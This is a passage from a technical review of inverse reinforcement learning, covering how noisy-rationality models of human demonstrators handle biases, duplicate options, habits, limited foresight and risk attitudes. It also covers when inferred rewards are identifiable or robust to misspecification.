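where c is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls once D passes it. A typical bias is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that a politically active woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller.

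Horter and colleagues trained models on questions in which the simulated annotator preferred the biased answer three times out of four. With a constant β, a reward model fitted to these labels scores the biased answer higher. If β is more than three times as large for unbiased choices as for biased ones, the reward model scores the unbiased answer higher, because each unbiased label then outweighs three biased ones. The resulting language models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the ordinary way and performed no worse on unrelated tasks.

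However, this is not quite a consistent model of how people choose, because β depends on which answer the annotator picked, so the probabilities of the two possible picks need not add up to 1. For example, if the unbiased answer is better by 1, and β is 0.9 for choosing it and 0.1 for choosing the other, the probabilities add up to 1.19. The method is better understood as a way of weighting evidence by its reliability. It also relies on the language model to recognise bias, and the biased labels were simulated, so the results do not establish how well it would work on the biases of real annotators.

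### Copies of an option

In this model, the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on what other options are available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a left-hand and a right-hand route are equally good, the model sends half the travellers along each. Adding a near-copy of the right-hand route, perhaps the same road with a different lane at the end, gives each of the three routes a third of the travellers, so two thirds now go right. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this problem with duplicates in 1960.

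In the hidden-tastes account, the problem arises because each copy gets its own independent shock. A traveller who likes the right-hand road today will like both versions of it. If the copies shared a single shock, the split would stay at 50/50.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this in *LESS is More* with people recruited online. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short routes around it, left and right. The other group saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, each with the same length and number of turns as the original. In the first group, 47.5% went left. If the odds between left and each right-hand route stay the same, this share should fall to 23% in the second group, but it fell only to 41%.

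The difference between 23% and 41% was statistically significant. But the second group had only 37 people, of whom about 15 went left, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 56%. The copies may have had no effect or a moderate one. The data are evidence against an effect as large as the model predicts, at least for people choosing among a handful of drawn routes.

Bobu and colleagues' repair divides each path's weight by the number of similar paths around it:

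p(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / Σ similarity(path, other path)

The sum runs over all paths, including the path itself, and similarity decreases as the distance between paths' features grows. Three near-identical routes each get a third of the usual weight, which leaves the share going left at 47.5%. The repair requires a list of features for judging similarity, and people may use different ones.

Bobu and colleagues also tested the similarity correction on a robot arm that learned from 12 users how to carry a coffee mug. An arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the observer has to compare each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives, and the inferred reward can depend on which alternatives are sampled. In two of three tasks, correcting for similarity made the inferences from a single demonstration more consistent, though they report that in one of those two the advantage disappeared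 with samples of 300 or more. When they combined all 12 users' demonstrations, the uncorrected model was more consistent.

In a sequential model, the point where equivalent options branch off can affect how often each is chosen. Suppose a traveller first turns left or right. The left turn leads to one road and the right turn to a junction with three, and all four roads are equally good. Under maximum causal entropy, the soft value of turning right is higher by log 3, or 1.10, so only 25% of travellers go left. Boltzmann choice on optimal values assumes that all later choices will be perfect, which makes the two turns equally valuable, so 50% go left and 17% take each right-hand road.

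Rawat and Rust call this pattern "label bias" because paths with fewer branches get a higher probability even when their total rewards are equal. They count its removal as an advantage of maximum causal entropy. Bobu and colleagues' participants behaved more as the supposedly biased model predicts. But that model doesn't solve the problem of duplicates in general either. If all four roads part at a single junction, it also gives a 25% probability of going left, so its predictions depend on how the analyst draws the map.

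Transport researchers have a repair that keeps the sequential structure, known as nested recursive logit. It lets the scale of the shocks differ between junctions:

V(s) = α(s) · log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α(s))

Three equal roads beyond a junction now add α(s) · log 3 to its value. If the roads are nearly the same, the traveller's tastes among them vary little, so α(s) should be small. With α(s) = 0.1, the added value is 0.11 and 47% of travellers go left. A value of about 0.26 would reproduce the 41% in the experiment. The observer has to estimate each α(s) from data or model it as a function of network features, such as the number of exits.

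### The value of having options

The bonus of log 3 appears whether or not anyone wants the extra roads. In general, n equally good actions are worth α · log n more than one of them alone. At α = 1, a room with ten identical doors, each worth 0, has a soft value of log 10 = 2.30. Given a choice between this room and a corridor worth 2, the soft policy enters the room 57.5% of the time, while Boltzmann choice on optimal values enters it 12% of the time.

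The soft policy may be right for a choice among ten restaurants, because the diner will prefer one of them depending on mood, and the best of ten independent Gumbel shocks averages 2.30. It is less suitable for ten identical doors, since mood gives no reason to prefer one. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, point to a similar oddity in standard models of shopping, which imply that almost everyone must buy something as the number of products grows without limit.

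Their solution is to charge for the size of the menu:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − κ · log n

The parameter κ measures choice aversion. At κ = 0 the equations are the soft Bellman equations, and at κ = 1 the bonus for identical options disappears. In control as inference, a uniform action prior has the same effect as κ = 1. A penalty on attention also has this effect if the chooser picks at random by default.

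The table shows how often each model enters the room instead of the corridor.

| Model | Ten doors worth 0 | One door worth 0, nine worth −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Bellman equations (κ = 0) | 57.5% | 12.6% |
| Boltzmann choice on optimal values | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Choice aversion (κ = 1) | 11.9% | 1.4% |

In the right-hand column, a chooser with κ = 1 avoids the room because finding the one good door among nine bad ones takes effort, or because they might open a bad one by accident. The soft Bellman equations cannot represent either reason. If a later choice is between rewards of 0 and −1, the soft policy picks −1 27% of the time and loses 0.27 on average. Yet the soft value of the choice is +0.31, because randomness adds to the value in these equations. If the randomness comes from mistakes, someone who knew they were prone to making them would want to avoid the choice.

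An observer can infer κ only by watching people choose between menus, because within a single menu the penalty applies equally to every option. Fudenberg and Strzalecki show that someone with one option wants to add a second only if they would choose it more than 1 − 2^(−κ) of the time. That threshold is 0% at κ = 0, 29% at κ = ½ and 50% at κ = 1.

Magazine subscriptions are another test. Price aside, a subscriber gives up the freedom to skip a dull issue but avoids having to decide whether to buy each one. Someone who would skip one issue in five when buying them individually, yet is more likely than not to subscribe, must have a κ above 0.32.

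The timing of decisions also matters. Suppose two equally good prizes will arrive in ten steps, and a person can decide now to choose between them either at the next step or at the last. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0, the act of choosing is worth 0.62 at the next step and 0.24 at the last, so under the soft policy the person picks the early decision 59% of the time. With κ above 1, choosing is a burden and the person would rather postpone it. Fudenberg and Strzalecki argue for allowing a positive κ because people tend to postpone decisions. Their argument is theoretical and rests on axioms and examples like these.

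Data on real journeys give little support to either view. In the Google Maps study, when the reward was linear, the full soft model predicted driving routes no better than Boltzmann choice based on optimal values. This may be because drivers dislike delays so much that every model assigns most of the probability to the best few routes.

### Habits and other repeated errors

For a given sequence of states, the model multiplies the probabilities of the actions, so a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more or less likely, even in the same state. But people have habits. Suppose demonstrators gamble 26.9% of the time on average, but differ so much from one another that a single observation of a person should count as much as everything known about people in general. After seeing someone gamble once, an observer should expect them to gamble again with probability 63%, and after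 three gambles in a row, 82%, but the soft policy's prediction stays at 26.9%.

Assuming that choices are independent also makes the observer overconfident. Suppose a commuter tosses a coin once to choose between two equally good routes, then takes the same route for 100 days. An observer who treats each day as a separate choice will infer a strong preference for that route.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, treat a person's whole policy as random. Their model starts with a distribution over policies and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person acts. A policy fixes what the person does in every state, so observing a quirk once raises the probability of the same quirk later. Tolpin's planner also treats the policy as random, drawing one and following it throughout.

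Laidlaw and Dragan found that their model predicted human behaviour and collaborated with people as well as models trained by imitation, but with far less data. It adapted to each person within a single episode. This supports the view that much of what looks like noise across a group of people is consistent behaviour by each individual.

Economists get a similar effect from tastes that persist. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, show that if a person's utilities are correlated over time, their behaviour can appear to depend on their history even though the past has no direct influence on it, because earlier choices are evidence about current tastes. The paper also proves that the idea is testable, because some patterns of choice are impossible however utilities change over time.

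Rawat and Rust say that econometricians assume independent shocks mainly to keep the computation manageable. Methods that allow for persistent shocks exist but are still computationally burdensome. With persistent shocks, the state has to include the person's current tastes, which the observer cannot see and must average over.

### False beliefs and short horizons

The soft Bellman equation for Q contains the true transition probabilities and a value function that extends to the end of the task, so the model assumes that the demonstrator knows those probabilities and plans that far ahead. Economists call the first assumption rational expectations. Suppose the demonstrator wrongly believes that the coin lands in their favor 70% of the time. The gamble then seems worth 0.8 to them, and they play safe only 55% of the time. An observer who assumes that they know the coin is fair infers θ = 0.2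 instead of 1. If they believe that the coin lands in their favor 80% of the time, they play safe 45% of the time, and the observer concludes that they want to lose money.

Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions still make the assumption. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods implicitly treat the recorded outcomes as the ones people expected.

When the reward is known, an observer can use people's choices to infer their beliefs instead of the reward. In professional tennis, for example, the server plainly wants to win the game. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study, by Rust and three co-authors, that set the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The study estimated what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances, and attributed their suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. If experts with strong incentives and years of practice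 have distorted beliefs, there is little reason to expect accurate ones from ordinary people in unfamiliar situations.

People also plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Suppose a path gives a reward of −0.1 at each of three steps and 5 at the fourth. Someone who considers only three steps sees only negative rewards and avoids the path, and an observer who assumes full planning concludes that they do not want the 5. Lowering the discount factor only partly captures this behavior, because it shrinks distant rewards gradually instead of cutting them off. With γ = 0.5, the 5 would still be worth 0.63, easily enough to outweigh the negative rewards.

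*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models with limited search explained people's choices better than full planning did. In those studies, time pressure made people plan less far ahead, and the prospect of a large loss could make them stop considering a line of action.

They built these findings into Fu and colleagues' classifier-based method. Their version learns one reward and several policies. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the steps after that. A separate network, the router, weights the policies based on the current state.

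Kim and colleagues tested it on two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a road on foot, with points for progress and finishing early and penalties for collisions. The policies had planning horizons of 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway and scored more the faster they drove. The planning horizons there were between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the participant's, on road layouts and traffic scenarios held out of training.

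| Model | Crossing the road | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Full horizon (Fu and colleagues' method) | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth for everyone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth can change between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth can change with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

For pedestrians, most of the improvement came from simply limiting foresight, while on the highway, more of it came from letting foresight vary with the state. Training also contributed to the gain, because Kim and colleagues trained the router directly to make the participants' recorded actions more probable, a step that the full-horizon method lacks.

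The average log-loss suggests another reason for caution. Uniform guessing among the five available actions has a log-loss of 1.61. For pedestrians, the full-horizon model scored 15.67 and the new model 1.58. The full-horizon model was therefore very overconfident, and mixing several policies tends to reduce overconfidence whatever the policies represent. The new model was only slightly better than uniform guessing on this measure, even though its top guess was right nearly two thirds of the time.

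If the inferred depth measures something real about a person, it should be related to other facts about them. Among pedestrians, people whose depth varied less reported more anxiety, with a correlation of −0.30, but the relationship was no longer significant after controlling for how well they did at the task. On the highway, more impulsive people changed their depth more when a car was close ahead. The correlation was 0.42 after the same control, but the estimates of how much each person's depth changed were not very consistent across repeated training runs. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the measure more directly by putting the same person under time pressure and seeing whether the inferred depth falls.

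A constant discount factor also can't explain some common preferences. Many people would take a reward of 1 today over 1.1 tomorrow, yet prefer 1.1 in 31 days to 1 in 30 days. No value of γ produces both preferences, because the 30-day delay multiplies both discounted rewards by γ³⁰ and leaves their order unchanged. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t days away by 1 + kt, produces both when k = 0.2. Under this model, people change their minds as the date approaches, so an observer has to decide whether to assume that they foresee this when they plan.

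### Attitudes to risk

The equation for Q accounts for uncertain outcomes only by averaging over them. If the reward is proportional to money, the model therefore assumes the demonstrator is indifferent between a sure 0 and an even chance of +2 or −2. Horter and colleagues cite prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, for the finding that people are more sensitive to losses than to equal gains.

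Suppose the demonstrator feels losses twice as strongly as gains. The gamble is then worth ½ · 2 − ½ · 4 = −1 to them, and they choose the safe option 88.1% of the time. An observer whose only feature is the payoff infers θ = 2 from these choices. Offered a sure 1 or a sure 0, where no loss is possible, the demonstrator would take the 1 on 73.1% of occasions. The observer would predict 88.1%, because they mistook the demonstrator's aversion to losses for a stronger preference for money.

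Adding a second feature for losses fixes this example, and features can represent any attitude to the outcome of a single step, but attitudes to the total are harder to represent. Suppose a person faces two tosses, each for +1 or −1. If the second toss always comes out opposite to the first, the total is 0. If it always matches the first, the total is +2 or −2. Any reward that adds up over steps gives both cases the same expected total reward, although most people would see the second as clearly riskier. To capture this difference, the observer has to include the running total in the state, which makes the planning problem larger.

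Another repair replaces the average with exponential utility, (1/λ) · log E[exp(λR)], using a negative λ so that the demonstrator is cautious instead of optimistic. At λ = −1, the gamble is worth −1.33 and the demonstrator takes the safe option 91% of the time. Again, an observer who sees only this one choice cannot distinguish caution from a larger θ. To tell them apart, the observer would have to vary the size of the gamble and offer some choices without risk.

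### Learning people's errors from examples

Real people have several of these quirks at once, and probably others that nobody has written down. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to learn the connection between rewards and behaviour from data instead of designing models of behaviour by hand.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's mistakes from examples instead of assuming a theory of them. They started with tasks for which both the reward and the person's policy were known, and trained a neural network built to resemble value iteration to predict the policy, mistakes included, from the reward. To infer a new person's reward, they adjusted a guess at it until the network's prediction matched that person's policy. The method needs enough examples of the mistakes, and nobody has extended it beyond problems small enough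 to list every state.

Schwarzer and colleagues train a network, without using a planner, to predict the reward in any given state directly from recorded behaviour. The network did nearly as well as possible on Shah and colleagues' benchmark and worked on simulated robot tasks with continuous movements. It can also learn from behaviour that isn't meant to earn the reward, such as pointing at what one wants.

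Both methods shift the difficulty from the model to the data. They need examples of behaviour for which the true reward is known, and the people in those examples must err in the same way as the people whose rewards the observer wants to infer. A game with a published score meets the first requirement, but it is much less certain that people play a game with the same biases they bring to choosing a pension. Without such data, the observer cannot in general use behaviour alone to separate what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it.

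### Predicting well without describing thought

Most users of these models need accurate predictions and do not believe that people compute soft values. They usually test a model by checking whether it still predicts behaviour when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust cite two cases in which researchers estimated a reward from the control group of a field experiment and then accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Rawat and Rust accept that people are not perfect optimisers, and cite as proof a chess program that beats every human.

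The defence of noisily rational models is strongest where the alternatives have little relevant data. Laidlaw and Dragan say these models can predict behaviour accurately in new environments without much data, as long as people there act close to optimally. A planner who wants to predict how traffic will respond to a bridge that has not been built has no behaviour to clone, so even a rough model of what drivers want is useful. In Kim and colleagues' road tasks, by contrast, behavioural cloning predicted participants better than any model with a reward, because there was plenty of data and the test situations resembled the training situations.

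An observer who uses θ to act on someone's behalf also needs to know that person's reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that models should represent people's reasons for acting, including concepts such as "considerate" or "reckless" that both describe and evaluate. Two drivers might avoid the road past a school, one because of the speed bumps and the other because driving there seems inconsiderate. Their records would be identical, and so would their inferred weights. If the council removed the speed bumps, only the first driver would want a navigation app to suggest that road.

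## Which rewards can be recovered, and what a wrong model of the demonstrator costs

Even unlimited records of a demonstrator who follows the soft policy exactly leave one number in the reward undetermined for each state. This ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, and records from a second environment can often resolve it. If the demonstrator does not follow the soft policy, the consequences are harder to bound, because a small error in the model of the demonstrator can sometimes reverse the inferred preferences.

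### One free number per state

The soft policy satisfies log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). An observer who knows π but not V can choose any function V of the state and work backwards to a reward:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

Under this reward, Q(s,a) is log π(a|s) + V(s). The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the exponentials of these Q-values sum to exp V(s). The soft Bellman equations therefore hold, and the soft policy is π. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that each choice of V gives exactly one reward and that no other rewards explain the policy.

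With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy fixes n(k − 1) of them, which leaves n free. For example, on a four-by-four grid with four actions, the policy fixes 48 of the 64 numbers.

Setting V to zero gives the reward log π, which explains the behaviour for any discount factor γ, because γ drops out of the formula. An observer with records from only one environment therefore cannot identify γ either, unless they restrict the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues treat γ as known for this reason.

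Any two rewards that explain the same policy differ only by potential shaping, once each is averaged over the next state. Along a path, the shaping terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the only changes that preserve the ranking of all policies are potential shaping, multiplying the reward by a positive number, moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward, and combinations of these. An observer with the right soft model therefore learns how the demonstrator would rank every policy in that environment, whereas a strictly optimal demonstrator's behavior reveals only which policies are best.

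The observer also cannot separate the scale of the reward from the temperature. This changes no ranking, but it matters when the observer compares the inferred reward with something measured on another scale. Suppose an assistant could raise the demonstrator's payoff by 1, but doing so has a downside worth 0.7 units of reward. If θ is 1, the assistant should act. But if it assumed a temperature of 0.5 when the true value is 1, it would infer that θ is 0.5 and refuse. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known temperature and warns that a wrong one may affect both the recovered reward and performance in a new environment.

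### A reward that fails when the environment changes

A demonstrator starts in state A. Action 1 has reward 2 and leads to state B, where the only action has reward −2. Action 2 has reward 0 and leads to state C, where the only action also has reward 0. With γ = 1, both paths have a total reward of 0, so the demonstrator takes each action half the time. A reward function that is zero everywhere predicts the same behaviour. The two reward functions differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 2 at B and 0 elsewhere.

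Now suppose action 1 leads to C and action 2 leads to B instead. Under the first reward, action 1 totals 2 and action 2 totals −2. Changing the discount factor also distinguishes the two rewards.

| Chance of action 1 | Reward of 2, then −2 | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 50% | 50% |
| Destinations swapped | 98% | 50% |
| Original destinations, γ = 0.5 | 73% | 50% |

Both rewards fit the original records perfectly, so those records cannot tell the observer which prediction to trust.

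The failure occurs because the payment of 2 is for taking the action. If the demonstrator received it for arriving in B, it would move with the destination, and both rewards would still predict 50%. But letting the reward depend on the outcome creates another ambiguity. In the gambling example, payoffs of +5 and −5 explain the demonstrator's choices as well as +2 and −2 do. If the coin then changed to win 90% of the time, the true payoffs would predict a safe choice 35% of the time, and the larger ones only 5%. The demonstrator's choices are also consistent with any reward for outcomes that never occurred in the old environment.

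Skalse and Abate conclude that none of the standard models of the demonstrator can guarantee the right optimal policy after an arbitrary change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor, even if the model is perfectly accurate. Changing the starting state does not cause this problem.

Outside knowledge can remove the ambiguity. If the observer knew that reward depends only on the state, they could infer from the even split between B and C that the two are equally good. Knowing the reward of one action in each state, as some of the regression methods assume, also works.

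### Evidence from a second environment

The swapped environment can also supply the missing evidence. Let x be how much more reward action 1 gives than action 2, and y how much more B gives than C. The log-odds of action 1 are x + y in the original environment and x − y after the swap. If a demonstrator chooses each action half the time in the original environment and action 1 98% of the time after the swap, the log-odds are 0 and about 4, so x is about 2 and y is about −2. Observing the demonstrator under two different discount factors γ would work equally well, because the log-odds in the original environment are x + γy.

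In general, the observer has two policies, π and π̃, from environments that share a reward but differ in their transition probabilities or discount factors. The two expressions for the reward must agree for every state and action:

log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′) = log π̃(a|s) + Ṽ(s) − γ̃ · Σₛ′ P̃(s′|s,a) · Ṽ(s′)

These equations are linear in the unknown soft values V and Ṽ. The four-by-four grid gives 64 equations in 32 unknowns. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is determined up to a constant if adding constants to V and Ṽ is the only change that preserves the equations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient, and applies it to two experts who share an environment but use different discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping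 and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the requirement in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if the same change to it counts as shaping in both environments.

For example, if a captain loves sunshine but no heading affects the weather in either environment, sunshine adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so records of the captain's headings can't reveal this preference. Missing it would matter if the captain could later choose a sunnier sea.

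Environments that differ only slightly may satisfy the condition but still give estimates too imprecise to be of much use. With 100 choices from each environment, the standard error of y is about 0.4 for the swapped destinations and 0.6 for discount factors of 1 and 0.5. For discount factors of 1 and 0.9, it is 2.8, which is larger than y itself.

Cao and colleagues show that if a task has a deadline and the final reward is known, records from one environment can be enough to recover the reward, without a second environment. As the deadline approaches, less of the future remains, so the policy changes from step to step even though the reward does not. For example, suppose a ship's moves are deterministic, it can stay in its starting cell, and it can reach every other cell within six moves. Its policy over a seven-step task then determines the reward up to a constant.

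This fails if the ship has to move exactly one cell at every step, because the ship then alternates between black and white squares, as on a chessboard. Adding c to the reward on every black square and subtracting c/γ on every white one would never change its choices.

### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations take a skilled person's time, while changing the friction of an object or the conditions in a driving simulator may be easy. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the observer choose the environment for each new batch of demonstrations. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the temperature is known.

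Their method measures the information in an environment by the curvature of the soft value with respect to the reward weights. High curvature in a direction means that the demonstrator's policy is sensitive to that combination of weights. In the example with B and C, the soft value curves only along x + y in the original environment and only along x − y in the swapped one. After 100 choices in the original environment, another 100 there would provide no information about x − y, so the observer should switch to the swapped one.

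The method first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the environment that is most informative about the aspects of the reward the observer knows least about. Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds the worst loss in any available environment is roughly proportional to 1/n, however many environments there are. In other environments, some error may remain even with unlimited data. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. A first phase much shorter than the theory prescribes also worked well in practice.

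### Which wrong models are tolerable

The demonstrator may not behave as the observer assumes. To study this, Skalse and Abate treat a model of behaviour as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The demonstrator uses one such function, and the observer infers the reward by inverting another. The observer's model is robust to this mismatch if the inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate define equivalence in two ways, as having the same optimal policies or as ranking all policies in the same order.

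| Observer's model | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | none | none |
| Boltzmann choice on optimal values | any, if every action has some chance and the best actions have the highest | a wrong temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong temperature |

Assuming the wrong temperature is tolerable only if the demonstrator's temperature is the same in every state. That condition fails for a person who chooses carefully when labels are clear and carelessly when they are hard to read.

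Maximum causal entropy tolerates less error in the model of the demonstrator than Boltzmann choice on optimal values does, because the soft policy's most likely action need not be the best one. In the earlier choice between a corridor and a room with ten identical doors, suppose each door is worth 1 more than the corridor. A Boltzmann demonstrator who values the room as if the later choice will be optimal enters it 73% of the time. An observer who assumes the soft policy adds log 10, or 2.30, to the room's value because it has ten doors. To explain the 73%, the observer must infer that each door is worth 1.30 less than the corridor, which reverses the demonstrator's preference.

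None of the three models is generally robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The discount factor result surprised Skalse and Abate because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. They expected a nearly correct value to give a nearly correct ranking, but left that case for later work.

### How large the errors can be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They show that an arbitrarily small error in either the assumed discount factor or the assumed transition probabilities can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one.

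Large rewards that nearly cancel can produce such errors. Suppose the demonstrator splits evenly between actions 1 and 2 in the original environment, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when it is 1. A reward of 100 for action 1, followed by −101.01 in B, explains the even split under the assumed discount factor. Under the true one, the two rewards add up to −1.01, so the predicted probability of action 2 is 73%. If both rewards were ten times as large, that probability would be almost 100%.

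An observer who penalises large rewards would avoid this one, but the penalty is safe only if the demonstrator's true reward is small. Some real decisions, such as taking out a loan, involve large payments that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results if the true reward meets the restriction.

They also prove that a small error in the observed policy can lead to the largest possible error in the reward, under any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward. In the gambling example, θ = 0.01 gives a 50.25% chance of a safe choice and θ = −0.01 gives 49.75%. These rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, but an observer would need about 40,000 choices to separate the two percentages by two standard errors. Confusing the two rewards would matter little to someone who is nearly indifferent, but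 because reward scale and temperature are inseparable, the same choices could come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses almost at random.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in the model by the KL divergence from the demonstrator's policy to the observer's model of it, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred weights. They prove that when actions are continuous, a demonstrator who differs only slightly from the model in every state can still cause a very large error in the weights. But the demonstrator in this proof is biased towards exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

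Their good news requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward weights, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

where θ̃ contains the inferred weights, θ* the true ones, π* is the demonstrator's policy and π̃ is the model's policy for the true weights. The squared error is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a good enough model guarantees accurate weights.

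For example, suppose the demonstrator's hidden tastes follow a normal distribution, but the observer assumes a Gumbel one. The demonstrator chooses the safe option 70.9% of the time instead of 73.1%, so the observer infers θ = 0.89 instead of the true value, 1. If θ is known to lie between −2 and 2, c is about 0.10 and the bound allows an error of up to 0.15, compared with the actual error of 0.11.

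In experiments with grid worlds and a lunar landing game, using both simulated biases and data from real people, Hong and colleagues also found that small errors in the demonstrator model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate object that the distance between weights is a poor measure of reward error, since weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but represent opposite preferences. They add that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward and does not establish when the concavity condition holds. That condition can fail even for the soft policy, as in the earlier example where a demonstrator could stop or toss a coin for a later choice, and tossing was equally likely at θ = 2 and θ = −2.

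The two analyses apply in different settings. If the observer uses a few good features and has varied data, the likelihood has a clear peak and Hong and colleagues' bound is informative. If the observer uses a neural network that can assign any reward to any state, large positive and negative rewards can cancel out, and the pessimistic results apply.

### Preferences that change with time

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gym membership to show how hyperbolic discounting causes changes of mind. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + t). From home, the whole plan seems worthwhile because its value is −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, but at the gym, exercising no longer seems worthwhile because its value is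 −16 + 15 = −1.

Such a person's behavior depends on how they handle the conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership but then goes home without exercising. A sophisticated person foresees that they won't exercise and never buys it. An observer must therefore know which kind of person they are watching as well as the discount function. Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each type, using Boltzmann choice instead of soft values.

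Even an observer who knows both cannot recover enough of the reward to work out what would be optimal under ordinary discounting. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of x now and −2x at the next step, while action 2 gives no reward. The person gives the next step half weight, so the two rewards cancel and the person is equally likely to choose either action, whatever x is. Under ordinary discounting with γ = 0.9, action 1 is worth −0.8x, so action 2 is better if x is 1 and action 1 is better if x is −1. The person behaves identically in both cases. Skalse and Abate prove that a problem of this kind arises in nearly every environment with a bounded length, unless γ equals the weight that the person gives to the next step. An assistant meant to serve someone's long-run preferences would therefore need evidence beyond their impatient choices.

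### Misjudged skill

A wrong temperature merely rescales the inferred reward if the observer has no other information about its scale. A Bayesian observer does have such information, because they start with a probability for each possible reward. Suppose they think θ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and see the demonstrator gamble once. If they assume a temperature of 1, the odds shift to 2.7 to 1 in favour of −1. At a temperature of 0.2 they shift to 148 to 1, and at a temperature of 5 to only 1.2 to 1. An observer who overestimates the demonstrator's rationality therefore draws far too strong a conclusion from a mistake, while one who underestimates it learns more slowly. The method of Villin and colleagues assumes a known temperature, and if that temperature is wrong, its guarantees about transfer include an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

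In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the observer specify only an upper bound on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, rather than a model of noise. The observer keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss is within their bound.

In the gambling example, let d be how much better the safe action is than the gamble, and suppose we know that d lies between −1 and 1. One demonstrator plays safe 73.1% of the time and loses at most 0.3 per choice on average. If d were negative, they would lose 0.731 · |d|, so d must be at least −0.41. A second demonstrator plays safe 95% of the time and loses at most 0.1, which raises the lower limit to −0.105.

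Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. If the demonstrators vary enough, the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would leave, even if none of them is nearly optimal. Kim and colleagues also construct data for which their error bound is arbitrarily small, while maximum entropy IRL keeps a fixed error even with a separate temperature for each demonstrator. They attribute this error to the likelihood objective, which tends to assign higher reward to whatever people do often.

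This approach still requires a rule for choosing among the consistent rewards, because a constant reward is consistent with every demonstrator. It may also exclude the true reward if a stated limit is too strict.

### When biased behaviour reveals more

An observer can learn more from some kinds of irrational behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour. A strict maximiser always plays safe when θ is positive, which reveals the sign of θ but not its size. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how far this extends by changing parts of Bellman's equation to simulate eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control. In 20 random environments with ten states each, an observer who knew the exact type and degree of irrationality updated a probability for each of 64 possible rewards.

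After 30 steps, every kind of irrationality except a distorted response to gains and losses had some setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did. A strong optimism bias was the most informative. Results in a more structured grid world were similar. In a driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference.

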